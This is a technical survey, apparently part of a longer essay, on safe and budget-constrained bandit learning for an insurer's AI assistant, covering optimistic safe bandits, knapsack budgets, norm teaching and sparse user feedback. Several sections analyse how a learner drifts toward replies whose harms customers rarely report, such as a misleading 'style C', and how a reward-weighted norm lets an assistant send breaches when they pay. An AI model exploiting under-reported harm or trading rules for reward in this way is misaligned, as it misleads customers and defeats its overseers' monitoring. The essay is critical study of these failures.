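A deployer without a known safe action has to accept some violations. The doubly optimistic rule from the first section does this by keeping an action available until the evidence shows that it is too harmful. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, extend the rule to actions described by features. They measure safety by the total excess,

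Σₜ max(0, h(aₜ) − τ),

so the learner can't offset a harmful round with a harmless one.

On the insurer's dial, such a learner starts with no evidence that θ is above zero, so it permits every setting. If customers like reassurance, it picks x = 1, which promises payment and has a harm of 0.5. It comes down to x = 0.64 after 100 conversations if its estimates are centred on the truth and it subtracts a margin of two standard errors instead of adding it. The total excess is about 3.6 by then and about 39 after 10,000 conversations. This is about 11 times the excess for a hundred times as many conversations, close to the √T growth that Chen and colleagues prove.

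In return, the deployer gets faster learning. Regret grows only with the square of log T, and so does the excess from actions that overshoot the limit by more than a fixed amount, however small. Smaller overshoots account for the √T growth in total excess. Chen and colleagues also prove that no method can keep both regret and excess below the order of √T on every problem, because T rounds of noisy data locate the limit only to within about 1/√T. A cautious learner loses reward by leaving a margin for that uncertainty, while an optimistic one slightly exceeds the limit.

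Chen and colleagues defend small violations with the example of a drug trial. Doctors set a limit on how far a liver-function score may drop, but a drop slightly beyond it has practically the same effect on the patient. They add that the limit applies to average harm, so a permitted action can still injure someone. Both points are sound for a graded harm. But no violation of the insurer's norm against promising coverage is negligible, because a customer with a written promise has a claim against the company however little the learner exceeds the limit on average. The largest violations also come at the start, when nobody has yet checked how the system behaves.

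*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) reduces the computation that both approaches need. Earlier methods with soft limits had to solve an NP-hard problem in every round, which can become impractical as the number of features and limits grows. The new method, COLTS, adds random noise to the estimates of reward and harm and takes the best action that satisfies the perturbed limits. It uses a single random draw to shift all the estimates, moving reward in one direction and harm in the other, because independent noise on each limit would give each one a separate chance of excluding the good actions.

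The version of COLTS that starts with a known safe action has zero violations with high probability. It computes a tentative action and moves it towards the safe one until even a pessimistic estimate meets the limit. Its regret still contains the factor that grows as the safe action's slack shrinks. Another version does not need a known safe action and repeats the random draw several times in each round. Its regret no longer depends on that slack, but its total excess over the limit can grow with √T.

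### Limiting the harm that occurs

An action can meet a limit on expected harm and still often cause harm above that limit. At the dial's highest safe setting of 0.60, average harm is 0.3, so with symmetric noise about half of all replies exceed 0.3. In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) limit the realised cost, the cost that actually occurs. Their learner chooses a dose between 0 and 1, and the cost in each round must stay below τ with probability at least 1 − δ. The dose scales both the average cost and the noise, so a larger dose is more harmful and less predictable.

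In this model, the insurer's limit becomes x · (θ + 0.1√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ 0.3. With δ = 1%, the highest permitted setting falls from 0.60 to about 0.37, even if θ is known exactly. The 1% applies to each conversation separately. To keep the chance of any excess during the month below 5%, the insurer would need δ = 0.0005%, which would lower the highest permitted setting to about 0.30.

In simulations with ten different limits, the algorithm broke the limit in 0.02% of rounds, while a baseline that controlled only expected cost broke it in 13% to 24%. The regret bound is of order d√T, the same as without the stricter limit, but regret is measured against the best policy that obeys the stricter limit.

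Dragazis and Pacchiano do not require the deployer to supply a safe action because, in their model, a dose of zero does no harm. Known bounds on the patient data and the unknown weights imply that a small range of doses above zero is also safe. The learner needs that range because it learns nothing from a dose of zero. The insurer's nearest equivalent to a zero dose is refusing to answer, which does harm a customer with a flooded kitchen.

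The stricter limit also adds nothing when harm either happens or doesn't. If a reply either commits the insurer (harm of 1) or doesn't (harm of 0), keeping realised harm below 1 with probability at least 99% is the same as keeping expected harm at or below 0.01. The method helps when harms vary in size, such as the amount by which an assistant overstates a payout.

### When a small change of wording is a breach

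All the methods that generalise from a safe starting point assume that harm changes predictably as the learner moves away from it. This assumption often fails for text. Suppose a claim is doubtful and the possible replies are "we will pay", "we will not pay", "we will refuse" and "we will not refuse". The first and last promise payment, which is a breach with a harm of 1, and the other two have a harm of 0. Suppose also that the model's only features are whether a reply contains "refuse" and whether it contains "not". A linear model fitted to the first three replies starts at 1 and subtracts 1 for each of these words. It predicts a harm of −1 for "we will not refuse", and more data on the first three replies makes it more confident in that prediction. A cautious learner using this model would certify a breach as the safest reply.

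Adding a feature for the combination of the two words fixes this case, but someone has to know that the combination matters. A smooth model needs a valid L instead of such features. Suppose "claims like yours usually go through" has a harm of 0.1, "your claim will go through" has a harm of 1, and the distance between them is 0.05. L must then be at least 0.9/0.05 = 18. With a limit of 0.3, even a learner with the exact harm value for the first sentence can certify only replies within 0.2/18, or about 0.011, of it. If other rewordings are also about 0.05 away, the learner can certify none of them and can use only the replies in its seed set.

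The problem doesn't depend on these particular numbers. A breach's harm is above the limit, so moving from an acceptable reply to a breach always raises harm by more than the acceptable reply's slack. Any L large enough to cover that increase therefore restricts the learner to steps shorter than the distance between the two replies. A smaller L lets the learner explore but makes its guarantee false.

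The deployer could instead measure distance by meaning. Language models can turn a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be close to those of sentences with similar meanings. A good embedding for this purpose would place explanations far from promises, and L could be small. But the deployer would have to show that no breach lies close to an acceptable reply, including replies that nobody has written yet. Tests can find counterexamples but can't rule them out. The embedding would also have to reflect the customer's claim as well as the wording of the reply.

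Dragazis and Pacchiano used embeddings from a language model to test their algorithm on battery data that included text descriptions. To make the linear assumption hold, they fitted a linear model to about half of the data and treated it as the truth when testing on the rest. The test therefore shows how the algorithm behaves when the assumption is true, but not whether real harm is linear in an embedding. Their embeddings had 2,048 dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a regret bound of d√T falls below T only after d² rounds, or about 4.2 million conversations, which would take the insurer 35 years.

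Text also lacks the partial steps that Pacchiano and colleagues' method needs. An assistant can average the embeddings of "please see clause 4" and "we will pay", but there may be no sentence at the midpoint, and a sentence close to it may still commit the insurer to paying. Choosing between the two replies at random gives their midpoint on average, but each customer still gets one reply or the other.

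If only 5% of harm is reported, a learner that counts unreported harm as zero would eventually permit every setting on the insurer's dial, including the outright promise.

The guarantees are more plausible for the numerical settings around a text system. For example, an insurer could let a learner adjust the size of a goodwill payment, starting from an amount the insurer already accepts. The amount can change in small steps, a slightly larger payment costs slightly more, and the accounts record every payment.

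## Bandits with knapsacks: a budget for total harm

Some norms concern how often something goes wrong over a period, not whether each reply was acceptable. An insurer may tolerate complaints about a pushy assistant as long as they stay rare. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) introduced a general model for such limits. Each action earns a reward and uses some amount of one or more resources. Every resource has a fixed budget, and play stops when any budget runs out.

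The examples in "Bandits with Knapsacks" are commercial, such as a shop that tries different prices on a stream of customers until it has sold its stock. The same mathematics limits harm if the budget is a number of complaints. The learner knows the budget and the number of rounds, but not how much each action earns or uses. The model also includes a null action, which earns nothing and uses nothing except time. For the insurer, the nearest equivalent is passing every customer to a member of staff.

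### Why the best policy is a mixture

Suppose the insurer accepts at most 50 complaints in 10,000 conversations. Its assistant has two styles of reply, neither of which promises coverage. Style A answers the question and suggests other things the customer might need. It is worth 1 point per conversation, and 1% of customers complain that it is pushy. Style B only answers the question. It is worth 0.6 points per conversation, and 0.2% of customers complain.

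Style A alone uses up the budget after about 5,000 conversations and earns 5,000 points. Style B alone earns 6,000 and leaves 30 complaints unspent. To find the best mixture, let n(A) and n(B) be the number of conversations in each style and solve a linear programme:

maximise n(A) + 0.6 n(B)

subject to 0.01 n(A) + 0.002 n(B) ≤ 50 and n(A) + n(B) ≤ 10,000.

The solution is to use style A in 3,750 conversations (37.5%) and style B in the other 6,250. The assistant then earns 0.75 per conversation, or 7,500 in total.

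The general programme has one variable for each action and one constraint for each resource, with time as one of the resources. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that no policy's expected reward can exceed the programme's optimal value, even if the policy is given all the rates and adapts to the remaining budget. They therefore measure regret against this value. An ordinary bandit algorithm looks for the single best action, but repeating one action can yield far less reward than mixing several. If each of ten actions uses up a different resource, cycling through them yields ten times as much reward as repeating any one.

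### Putting a price on complaints

Every linear programme has a dual, which assigns a price to each resource. For the insurer, the price of a complaint is 50 points and the price of a conversation is 0.5. At those prices, the resources used by a reply in style A are worth 0.01 × 50 + 0.5 = 1 point and those used by a reply in style B are worth 0.6, which is what each reply earns. The price of a complaint is also the value of a larger budget, so if the insurer allowed a 51st complaint, the best total would rise by 50 points.

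A fixed penalty can't produce the mixture, even if the insurer guesses it almost perfectly, so the penalty has to change as the learner uses up the budget. With a penalty of 49 points per complaint, style A scores 0.51 and style B 0.502, so the learner always uses style A and causes about 100 complaints. At 51 points, it always uses style B and causes about 20.

The algorithm PrimalDualBwK, by Badanidiyuru and colleagues, adjusts the prices in every round:

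1. For each action, it divides the upper confidence bound on the reward by the cost of the resources used, taking the lower confidence bound on each amount.
2. It takes the action with the highest ratio.
3. It multiplies each resource's price by (1 + ε)^ℓ, where ℓ is the lower bound on the amount that the action used and ε is √(ln J / B) for J resources with budget B.

A resource that the learner uses quickly therefore becomes expensive, which steers the learner towards other actions.

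Suppose first that the learner knows the rates. The algorithm rescales time, the second resource, to a budget of 50 as well, so each conversation uses 0.005 units. The weights on complaints and time both start at 1, and style B earns more points per unit of weighted resource use. Style B uses up time faster than complaints, so the weight on time rises faster. After about 2,080 conversations, time has twice the weight of complaints, and the two styles earn equally well. From then on, each reply in style A raises the weight on complaints relative to time, and each reply in style B lowers it. The assistant settles at 37.5% style A and finishes the month with about 7,190 points and 44 complaints.

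The learner does much worse when it doesn't know the rates, because complaints are rare and measuring their rate takes many conversations. The algorithm's confidence radius includes a constant of order log(JTK) for K actions and T rounds. If that constant is ln 40,000, or about 10.6, the lower bound on style A's complaint rate stays at zero until the assistant has used style A about 2,800 times and received 28 complaints. Until then, the algorithm treats style A as if it caused no complaints. The bound then rises too slowly to make a difference, and the assistant runs out of budget after roughly 5,100 conversations with about 5,050 points. It would have earned more by using only style B.

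The regret bound allows for losses of this size. With OPT as the expected total reward of the best policy, the algorithm's regret is at most of the order of

√(K · OPT) + OPT · √(K/B),

apart from logarithms. The first term is the usual cost of learning which actions are rewarding. The second is the cost of learning which ones use up the budget, and it is large when the budget is small. For the insurer, the terms are about 120 and 1,500, before constants and logarithms. With ten times the traffic and ten times the budget, the bound falls from 22% of the best total to 7%. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case* (2020) describes another method that achieves the optimal rate. It slightly reduces the budget and solves an optimistic version of the linear programme in each round.

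The cautious learners in the previous section treat an untested action as harmful until they have evidence that it is safe. A knapsack learner can assume an untested action is harmless until it learns otherwise, because one trial uses at most one unit of the budget. The only safe action it needs to know in advance is the null action, but it makes its worst mistakes early.

### Different customers, different prices

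The basic method suits a language model better than the safe linear methods do. Each style can be a different written instruction to the same model, and the learner only has to count how often each one leads to a complaint. It doesn't need an embedding or the assumption that similar sentences cause similar harm. But the method assumes that each style's complaint rate stays the same all month, and it doesn't use information about the customer.

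That knowledge can be valuable. Suppose half the conversations are about phones and half about homes, and style A draws complaints from 0.4% of phone customers and 1.6% of home customers, so its average is still 1%. If style B's rate is 0.2% for both groups, the best policy uses style A for every phone customer and about 29% of home customers. It earns about 8,570 points with the same 50 complaints.

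Agrawal and Devanur (2015), in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks*, assume that reward and resource use are both weighted sums of d features. Their algorithm builds confidence ellipsoids like CLUCB's and subtracts the price of an action's resource use from its optimistic reward. To set the scale of the prices, it must know roughly how much reward a unit of budget can buy, so it spends the first √T rounds on whichever actions it is least certain about. Its regret is of the order of

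(OPT/B + 1) · d√T,

apart from logarithms. The proof requires a budget larger than d · T^(3/4), which is 1,000 complaints per feature in a month of 10,000 conversations. The insurer allows 50. If it kept its allowance at 0.5% of traffic and used a single feature, the theorem would apply only after 1.6 billion conversations.

Slivkins, Sankararaman and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints*, replace the linear model with any regression method that can learn the true expected rewards and costs. They set up a repeated game between two algorithms. One picks an action, and the other picks weights λᵢ for the resources. For upper limits, the payoff is

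reward + η · Σᵢ λᵢ (1 − (T/B) · costᵢ).

The first algorithm chooses actions to raise this payoff, and the second sets the weight to lower it, so the weight shifts towards whichever budget the first is using too quickly. For the insurer's complaints, the bracket averages −1 for style A and 0.6 for style B. The first algorithm uses a rule like C-SquareCB's, which gives an action less probability the worse its predicted payoff.

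The method also handles lower limits, such as a requirement to answer at least 8,000 questions without passing them to staff. It keeps running until the end of the month, so it can exceed a budget. If some policy meets every limit with a known margin ζ, both the regret and the overshoot are at most on the order of (T/B) · √T/ζ, ignoring logarithms and factors for the number of actions. If the budget is proportional to T, both can grow as T^(3/4) without a margin, while with a constant margin, aiming for a slightly smaller budget removes the overshoot. The insurer has a margin of 0.6, because style B uses only 40% of the allowance, but the bound for two styles and no context is still about 47,000, more than the month's 10,000 conversations.

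### Spend now or save for the storm

These guarantees assume that customers arrive at random from a population that doesn't change. If conditions can change, the learner faces what Slivkins and colleagues call the "spend-or-save dilemma". Suppose that in the first half of the month, each complaint the assistant risks brings one extra unit of reward. In the second half, each brings three units if a storm has left customers needing fuller advice, and none otherwise. A learner that spends a share x of its budget in the first half and saves the rest gets a fraction x of the best possible total if there is no storm, and 1 − 2x/3 if there is. The most it can guarantee is 60% of the best possible total, which it does by spending 60% of its budget in the first half. More data from the first half wouldn't help, because the best split depends on whether a storm comes in the second.

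Immorlica, Sankararaman, Schapire and Slivkins (2019) introduced the adversarial version of the problem. Slivkins and colleagues recount that algorithms for it can guarantee only a fraction of the usual benchmark, even if conditions change just once. Slivkins and colleagues obtain regret that becomes negligible per round when conditions rarely change, but only against a weaker benchmark. They also note that the dilemma remains if each type of customer behaves consistently and only the order of arrival is unpredictable.

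The strongest recent result avoids this dilemma by letting the learner overspend. In *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts*, Sarkar and Sinha (2026) let customers arrive in any order and prove expected regret of order √(KTU), where U is the total squared error of the learner's predictions. They need no margin and allow a budget of any size, while earlier methods either had weaker bounds or relied on a margin or a known distribution of customers. However, the learner's total cost can reach the order of √(KTU) + B log T, ignoring logarithmic factors in the first term, so it can spend the whole budget before the storm and spend it again afterwards.

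The insurer would far exceed its complaint budget. The algorithm applies a penalty of λe^(λQ) points per complaint, where Q is the number of complaints so far and λ is 1/(8√(KTU) + 2B). If U is only 1, the penalty starts at 0.0008 points and is still below 0.001 after 100 complaints. Style A remains the better choice until the penalty reaches 50, so the assistant uses it in nearly every conversation and causes almost 100 complaints, twice the budget. The proof's upper limit on expected complaints is about 12,800, more than the number of conversations. The theorem describes how complaints grow over very long runs and does not protect an insurer with a monthly allowance of 50.

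### Expected complaints and actual complaints

The linear programme meets its budget only on average. If the insurer knew both complaint rates exactly and used the 37.5% mixture, it would have about a 46% chance of receiving more than 50 complaints, and a 7% chance of more than 60. To have a 95% chance of staying within 50, it would need to aim for an average of 39. The assistant would then use style A in about 24% of conversations and earn 6,950 points instead of 7,500.

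*Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2026) uses a similar buffer when choosing among language models, along with a running tally, or queue, of how far satisfaction has fallen short. The buffer shrinks in proportion to 1/√T because random variation matters less over a longer run.

The original stopping rule limits the actual count, because the assistant switches to the null action once it has used up the budget. This works only if complaints arrive immediately. If customers take two weeks to complain, an assistant that always uses style A has caused 50 complaints by the middle of the month but doesn't receive the fiftieth until the end, when it has caused 100.

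A limit on the total also permits bad stretches, as monthly checkpoints did for conservative bandits. If the assistant used style A for the first 3,750 conversations and style B for the rest, customers would at first complain at twice the acceptable average rate. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) warns that this is a problem when someone monitors compliance over sliding windows, or when behaviour must not swing back and forth, as in clinical trials. Methods that adjust prices can also cause such swings, including when developers use them to fine-tune language models.

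### Which norms a budget can express

Treating a norm as a budget is reasonable when the harms are small, roughly interchangeable and worth trading for something useful. Complaints about pushiness fit this description, as do unnecessary refusals if the insurer's staff can handle 500 avoidable calls a month but not 5,000. Goodwill payments fit best, because the insurer already sets a money budget for them and records each one. Dragazis and Pacchiano accept that limits on total or average harm are enough in some applications, but argue that many safety-critical settings need a limit at every step.

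A budget turns the rule against promising coverage from a prohibition into an allowance, which the learner will use up if promises are popular. Lowering the budget towards zero doesn't solve this, because once B is no larger than the number of actions, the second term of the regret bound is at least as large as OPT and the theorem guarantees nothing. An insurer that allows one wrongful promise a month also learns very little, since it can't tell from a single promise which of several doubtful phrases customers rely on.

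Every deployer tolerates some accidental breaches in practice, because no assistant is perfect and the only way to have none is to switch it off. But this tolerance doesn't extend to deliberate breaches. An insurer that expects one or two wrongful promises a month would still want the assistant to avoid each of them, and would object if it made one deliberately because there was room in the budget.

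Only reported harm counts against the budget, so the learner shifts towards actions whose harms people report least. Suppose the insurer adds a style C, which hints that the claim will succeed. Customers like it, so it is worth 0.9, but it misleads 4% of them. If only one in 20 misled customers complains before the month ends, style C has a recorded complaint rate of 0.2%, the same as style B's. The linear programme then replaces style B entirely with style C. The insurer still records 50 complaints, but about 250 customers wrongly believe that it will pay.

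## Learning norms from a teacher's examples and rare reports

A learner that counts complaints can protect only customers who complain. It can instead learn the norm before deployment, from a teacher who labels every example. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' film recommender for children, parents label some films as suitable or unsuitable when they set up the account, and the recommender has to work out the rule behind the labels.

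### Teaching first, acting later

Their algorithm, behaviour-constrained Thompson sampling, has two phases. In the teaching phase, the learner picks an action in each of N contexts, and the teacher says whether that action is allowed. In the second phase, the learner serves real users for T rounds. It receives a reward after each action but no feedback on whether the action broke the norm.

The learner keeps two linear models. One predicts reward and goes on learning. The other predicts acceptability from the teacher's labels and stops changing when the teaching ends. In each round, the learner draws random weights for both models, as in ordinary Thompson sampling, and uses them to calculate a sampled reward r̃ and a sampled acceptability ẽ for each action a in context x. It takes the action with the highest value of

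σ · r̃(x, a) + (1 − σ) · ẽ(x, a).

The deployer chooses σ. At σ = 0 the learner follows only the learned norm, and at σ = 1 only the reward.

At the insurer, a compliance officer could teach the learner by labelling draft replies that no customer has received. The learner can then propose an outright promise of coverage, and the officer can label it forbidden, without harming anyone. But at a minute per draft, 5,000 labels take about 83 hours of the officer's time.

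Balakrishnan and colleagues prove two regret bounds. The first compares the learner with the policy that earns the most reward, whether or not it respects the norm. Leaving out constants, the bound is

σ · d² · T^((1+z)/2) · ln T + (1 − σ) · D · T,

where d is the number of features and z is a constant between 0 and 1. The second term grows linearly with time. D depends on the weights of the two models, and the authors explain that the ordinary bound returns when the norm and the reward favour similar policies. (Their formula for D adds the two sets of weights, although this explanation fits a difference.) Linear regret is what a deployer should expect here, because an obedient assistant gives up the extra 0.2 that a promise would earn in each conversation.

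The second theorem uses a different comparison, a policy that knows both true models and combines them with an ideal weight σ\*. The bound becomes

max(σ\*, σ) · d² · T^((1+z)/2) · ln T + max(1 − σ\*, 1 − σ) · d² · N^((1+z)/2) · ln N,

which grows more slowly than T. As stated, the theorem covers every σ, and that can't be right. If σ\* is 1 and σ is 0, the comparison policy pursues reward while the learner ignores it, so the learner loses a fixed amount whenever reward and norm conflict. The result is plausible only if the deployer has already found the right weight. Neither theorem limits the number of violations.

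### Films and blood thinners

The evidence on violations comes from experiments, the first of which used ratings from MovieLens, a public collection, for 100 users and 1,000 films. In each of 50,000 rounds, the learner saw a film's genres and chose a user to recommend it to. The researchers gave the users random ages and decided which genres each of seven age groups could see. A film was forbidden to a user if any of its genres was. In the teaching phase, the learner chose its queries either at random or by Thompson sampling. The table gives the average number of violations over five runs.

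| σ | Random queries, 5,000 labels | Random queries, 50,000 labels | Thompson queries, 5,000 labels | Thompson queries, 50,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 177 | 1 | 787 | 322 |
| 0.25 | 258 | 7 | 572 | 349 |
| 0.5 | 646 | 200 | 878 | 525 |
| 0.75 | 3,045 | 2,582 | 4,834 | 2,198 |
| 1 | 24,155 | 27,541 | 22,007 | 23,390 |

The labels have no effect at σ = 1, so the differences in the last row show how much the results vary between sets of runs. At lower values of σ, a learner with enough random labels performed nearly as well as a "masked" agent, which knows the rules and removes forbidden actions before choosing. With 100,000 random labels and σ = 0.25, the learner committed no violations, and its regret averaged 0.222 per round, slightly lower than the masked agent's 0.229.

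Random queries taught the norm better than Thompson sampling, which surprised the researchers. With Thompson queries and σ = 0, violations rose from 296 to 489 when the number of labels increased from 10,000 to 100,000. A likely reason is that Thompson sampling favours actions it predicts the teacher will accept, so it collects few labels on the others. Avoiding those actions makes sense when a bad action hurts someone, but a rejected proposal does no harm during teaching, and the learner needs examples of both acceptable and unacceptable actions to find the boundary between them.

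The film norm was easy to learn because it depended only on age and genre, and the learner saw each film's genres. The second, harder experiment concerned warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies between patients. The learner saw 39 features of each patient and chose a low, medium or high dose, or none. The researchers added two invented features at random and forbade the drug to patients who had both. After 50,000 labels, the learner with σ = 0.25 made about 1,500 errors in 20,000 rounds, while its regret was about the same as the masked agent's. A 7.5% error rate like this would give the insurer 750 prohibited replies a month.

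The invented norm was unrelated to which dose was correct, so the learner could earn extra reward only by breaking the norm. An insurer whose customers like promises faces a similar conflict between reward and norm.

### Why a weighted sum is not a constraint

The selection rule gives the norm least influence in doubtful cases, where the insurer most needs it. The rule picks a breach whenever its advantage in reward is more than (1 − σ)/σ times its disadvantage in acceptability. At σ = 0.25 that factor is 3. If the learner is sure that promises are forbidden (acceptability 0) and explanations are allowed (acceptability 1), a promise would need a reward advantage of more than 3, and it has only 0.2. But the learner may be unsure about "claims like yours usually go through" and put its acceptability at 0.90, against 0.95 for quoting the clause. If customers like this reassuring reply as much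 as a promise, its reward advantage is also 0.2, which is more than 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, so the assistant sends it.

A large enough reward can also lead the assistant to commit a clear breach. If the insurer starts counting sales in the reward and the advantage of promising rises from 0.2 to 4, the assistant promises coverage at σ = 0.25, even though σ and the norm have not changed.

A constraint removes forbidden replies before the learner compares rewards, so the learner can't choose one, however high its reward. The safe linear methods work this way. The masked agent uses the true rules as its constraint, and a learner could instead use a confidence bound on its learned estimate of each reply's acceptability.

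Setting σ to 0 stops the trade, but the learner then ignores what customers find helpful. Its acceptability model is also frozen, so the random draws are as noisy in the last month as in the first, and violations keep accumulating in proportion to traffic. If the compliance staff change a rule in March, the assistant still follows the old one in April. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest letting the learner query the teacher during use, which the next section covers.

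### Feedback on only one of two decisions

Once the assistant is in use, it can get feedback on a doubtful reply only if it sends that reply, not if it quotes the clause instead. Learning theorists call this the apple tasting problem. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to a 1992 toy example by Helmbold and colleagues, in which a worker in a packaging plant judges apples by their looks and learns an apple's quality only by tasting it.

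A learner deciding which apples to taste can make two kinds of mistake, tasting a rotten apple or discarding a good one, and it finds out only about the first. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter. Users don't check the spam folder, so the filter seldom gets feedback on the genuine emails it hides.

Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert a learner that needs feedback on every decision into one that needs it only after tasting. If the original learner wrongly accepts at most M₊ times and wrongly rejects at most M₋ times, the converted one makes at most

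M₊ + 2√(T · M₋)

mistakes on average in T rounds. Random tasting accounts for the square root. If the learner tastes a share p of the apples it would otherwise discard, it wastes at most pT tastings, and it discards about 1/p good apples before it discovers each of its M₋ errors. The total, pT + M₋/p, is smallest when p = √(M₋/T). With 10,000 conversations and M₋ = 4, p is 2%. The assistant would send up to 200 replies a month that it believes to be breaches, in order to find out where it is too strict.

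The number of unavoidable mistakes depends on which norms are possible. If exactly one phrase is forbidden, the assistant can send everything until its first breach reveals that phrase, so it makes only one mistake. If exactly one phrase on an endless list is acceptable, Raman and colleagues prove that the expected number of mistakes grows with √T. For some sets of possible norms it grows in proportion to T, so the learner's error rate never falls toward zero. When the labels are noisy, regret grows with √T, up to logarithmic factors, for every set of norms that is learnable with full feedback. These results don't weight a breach more heavily than an unnecessary refusal, though the insurer would.

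*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) shows that if a set of norms is learnable in the easiest setting with full feedback, a learner can learn it without making random choices. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner chooses which case to judge next from a known collection, but still gets no feedback on the cases it rejects.

An insurer has an advantage over the packaging plant because a compliance officer can judge a withheld draft without sending it. The officer has time to review only a limited number of drafts.

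### What silence can mean

Apple tasting assumes that a taste always reveals the apple's quality. But a customer who receives a prohibited promise may say nothing, so the insurer often learns nothing even from the replies it sends. In *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome*, Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues (2024) study learners that don't always see a result. If each result is visible with the same probability γ, the best achievable regret with K actions over T rounds is on the order of √(KT/γ), ignoring logarithmic factors. With γ = 2%, that is about seven times the regret when every result is visible.

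Missing feedback does more damage when it isn't missing at random. Mahrooghi and colleagues describe readers who leave a website without comment when an article is irrelevant, so the site overestimates how good its recommendations are. They prove that a learner's regret can grow linearly with time if the learner ignores a variable that affects both the result and the chance of seeing it. Whether the insurer later refused the claim could be such a variable, because a customer who was promised payment and then paid has no reason to complain. They correct for this by estimating results separately for each value of the variable, then averaging the estimates, weighting each by how common that value is.

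*Contextual Bandit with Missing Rewards* (Bouneffouf, Upadhyay and Khazaeni, 2020) replaces each missing reward with an estimate from similar contexts. This method beat an ordinary contextual bandit on several real datasets. It would be risky for the insurer where a small difference between two cases separates an explanation from a breach.

A learner in these models at least knows which results are missing. When feedback comes from complaints, the absence of a report could mean that the reply was acceptable or that nobody reported a violation. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys methods for data of this kind, such as medical records that list diagnosed diseases but not the diseases a patient doesn't have. It explains that a learner can't tell from the data alone whether positive cases are rare or rarely labeled. Two reports in 10,000 conversations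 could mean 10 violations with a reporting rate of 20%, or 100 violations with a reporting rate of 2%.

Treating silence as approval does limited damage if every violation is equally likely to be reported. Bekker and Davis show that the learner then still ranks replies correctly from most to least harmful. But it misjudges how likely each reply is to be harmful, which matters when enforcing a limit such as 1%. Often, the violations that most resemble acceptable replies are the least likely to be reported. Customers may report "we will pay for your new kitchen" far more often than "claims like yours usually go through". The learner would then judge the second phrase to be much safer than it is.

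### How long silence must last

If violations occur at rate v and the reporting rate is q, the probability that n conversations pass without a report is (1 − vq)ⁿ, or about e^(−vqn). This falls to 5% when

n = ln 20 / (vq) ≈ 3/(vq).

If only 2% of violations are reported, an insurer that wants 95% confidence that violations occur in fewer than 0.1% of conversations needs 3/(0.001 × 0.02) = 150,000 conversations without a report, or 15 months of its traffic. If every violation were reported, it would need 3,000.

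If the true rate is 0.1%, the assistant commits about 150 violations during those 15 months. This number is 3/q and doesn't depend on v, so a stricter target lengthens the wait but doesn't change how many violations must happen before the insurer has a 95% chance of hearing about one. Checking an individual phrase takes even longer. If the assistant uses a doubtful phrase in 1% of conversations, it will take 125 years to use that phrase 150,000 times.

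The calculation also requires the insurer to know q. If the true reporting rate is 1%, 15 months without a report rule out only violation rates above 0.2%. Bekker and Davis list assumptions under which the labelling rate, here q, can be measured. One is that some group of cases is known to be all positive. The insurer could build such a group by having staff find 100 breaches in old transcripts, then check how many had led to a report. If two had, the estimate of q would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 7%. If q were actually 0.2%, the wait would be 12.5 years rather than 15 months.

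Reading conversations at random is more reliable than waiting for complaints, because staff know exactly what share of conversations they read, and that share doesn't depend on which customers complain. If they read 2% of conversations, or 200 a month, and recognise every breach they read, they also need 15 months to rule out a breach rate of 0.1%. Reading 1,000 a month shortens this to three months.

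Bandit theory calls this kind of spot check "label-efficient" learning, in which the learner may see only m results in n rounds. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), the best worst-case regret with K actions is of order n√(K/m), and the learner can choose when to look at random, with probability m/n in each round. With two possible replies and 10,000 conversations, the formula gives a regret of 1,000 for 200 checks and 141 for checking every conversation. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to sets of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen frequency. Its method asks for the right answer in a T^(−1/3) share of T rounds, or about 460 in 10,000, and the frequency falls short of its target by an amount also of order T^(−1/3).

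Delays in reporting also lengthen the wait. If customers discover a false promise only when the insurer rejects their claim three months later, a lack of complaints about the latest three months of conversations is not evidence that the assistant made no false promises in them. The insurer therefore has to wait 18 months instead of 15, and at a violation rate of 0.1% the assistant misleads another 30 customers in those three months. The delay may be longer for advice about flood cover, because customers may not discover an error until the next flood.

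### How often users react, and to what

Recent studies of language models in use confirm that users rarely react to responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google developers and a coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Their next message had a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns, usually negative. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a "love" reaction.

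Praise is especially scarce. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges from a public collection of chats and found that 82% of follow-up messages contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives a similar figure for praise, 1.25%, and explains that satisfied users often just leave. Dissatisfied users can also stop giving feedback, as one participant in *Feedback by Design* (2026) did when the AI got basic things wrong more than twice.

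Feedback is more common in long conversations. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of the later messages. But an insurer can't use any of these figures as its reporting rate, because they count reactions to all kinds of answers rather than reports of violations, and customers may even welcome violations.

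Edits are a richer signal. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies writing assistants whose users correct a draft before using it. An unedited draft counts as an "empty edit" and receives no penalty, so silence is treated as approval. This is reasonable when users need the text to be right, and might suit an insurer whose staff check the assistant's drafts before sending them. Customers who get a promise of coverage directly from the assistant don't edit it, so they don't provide this signal.

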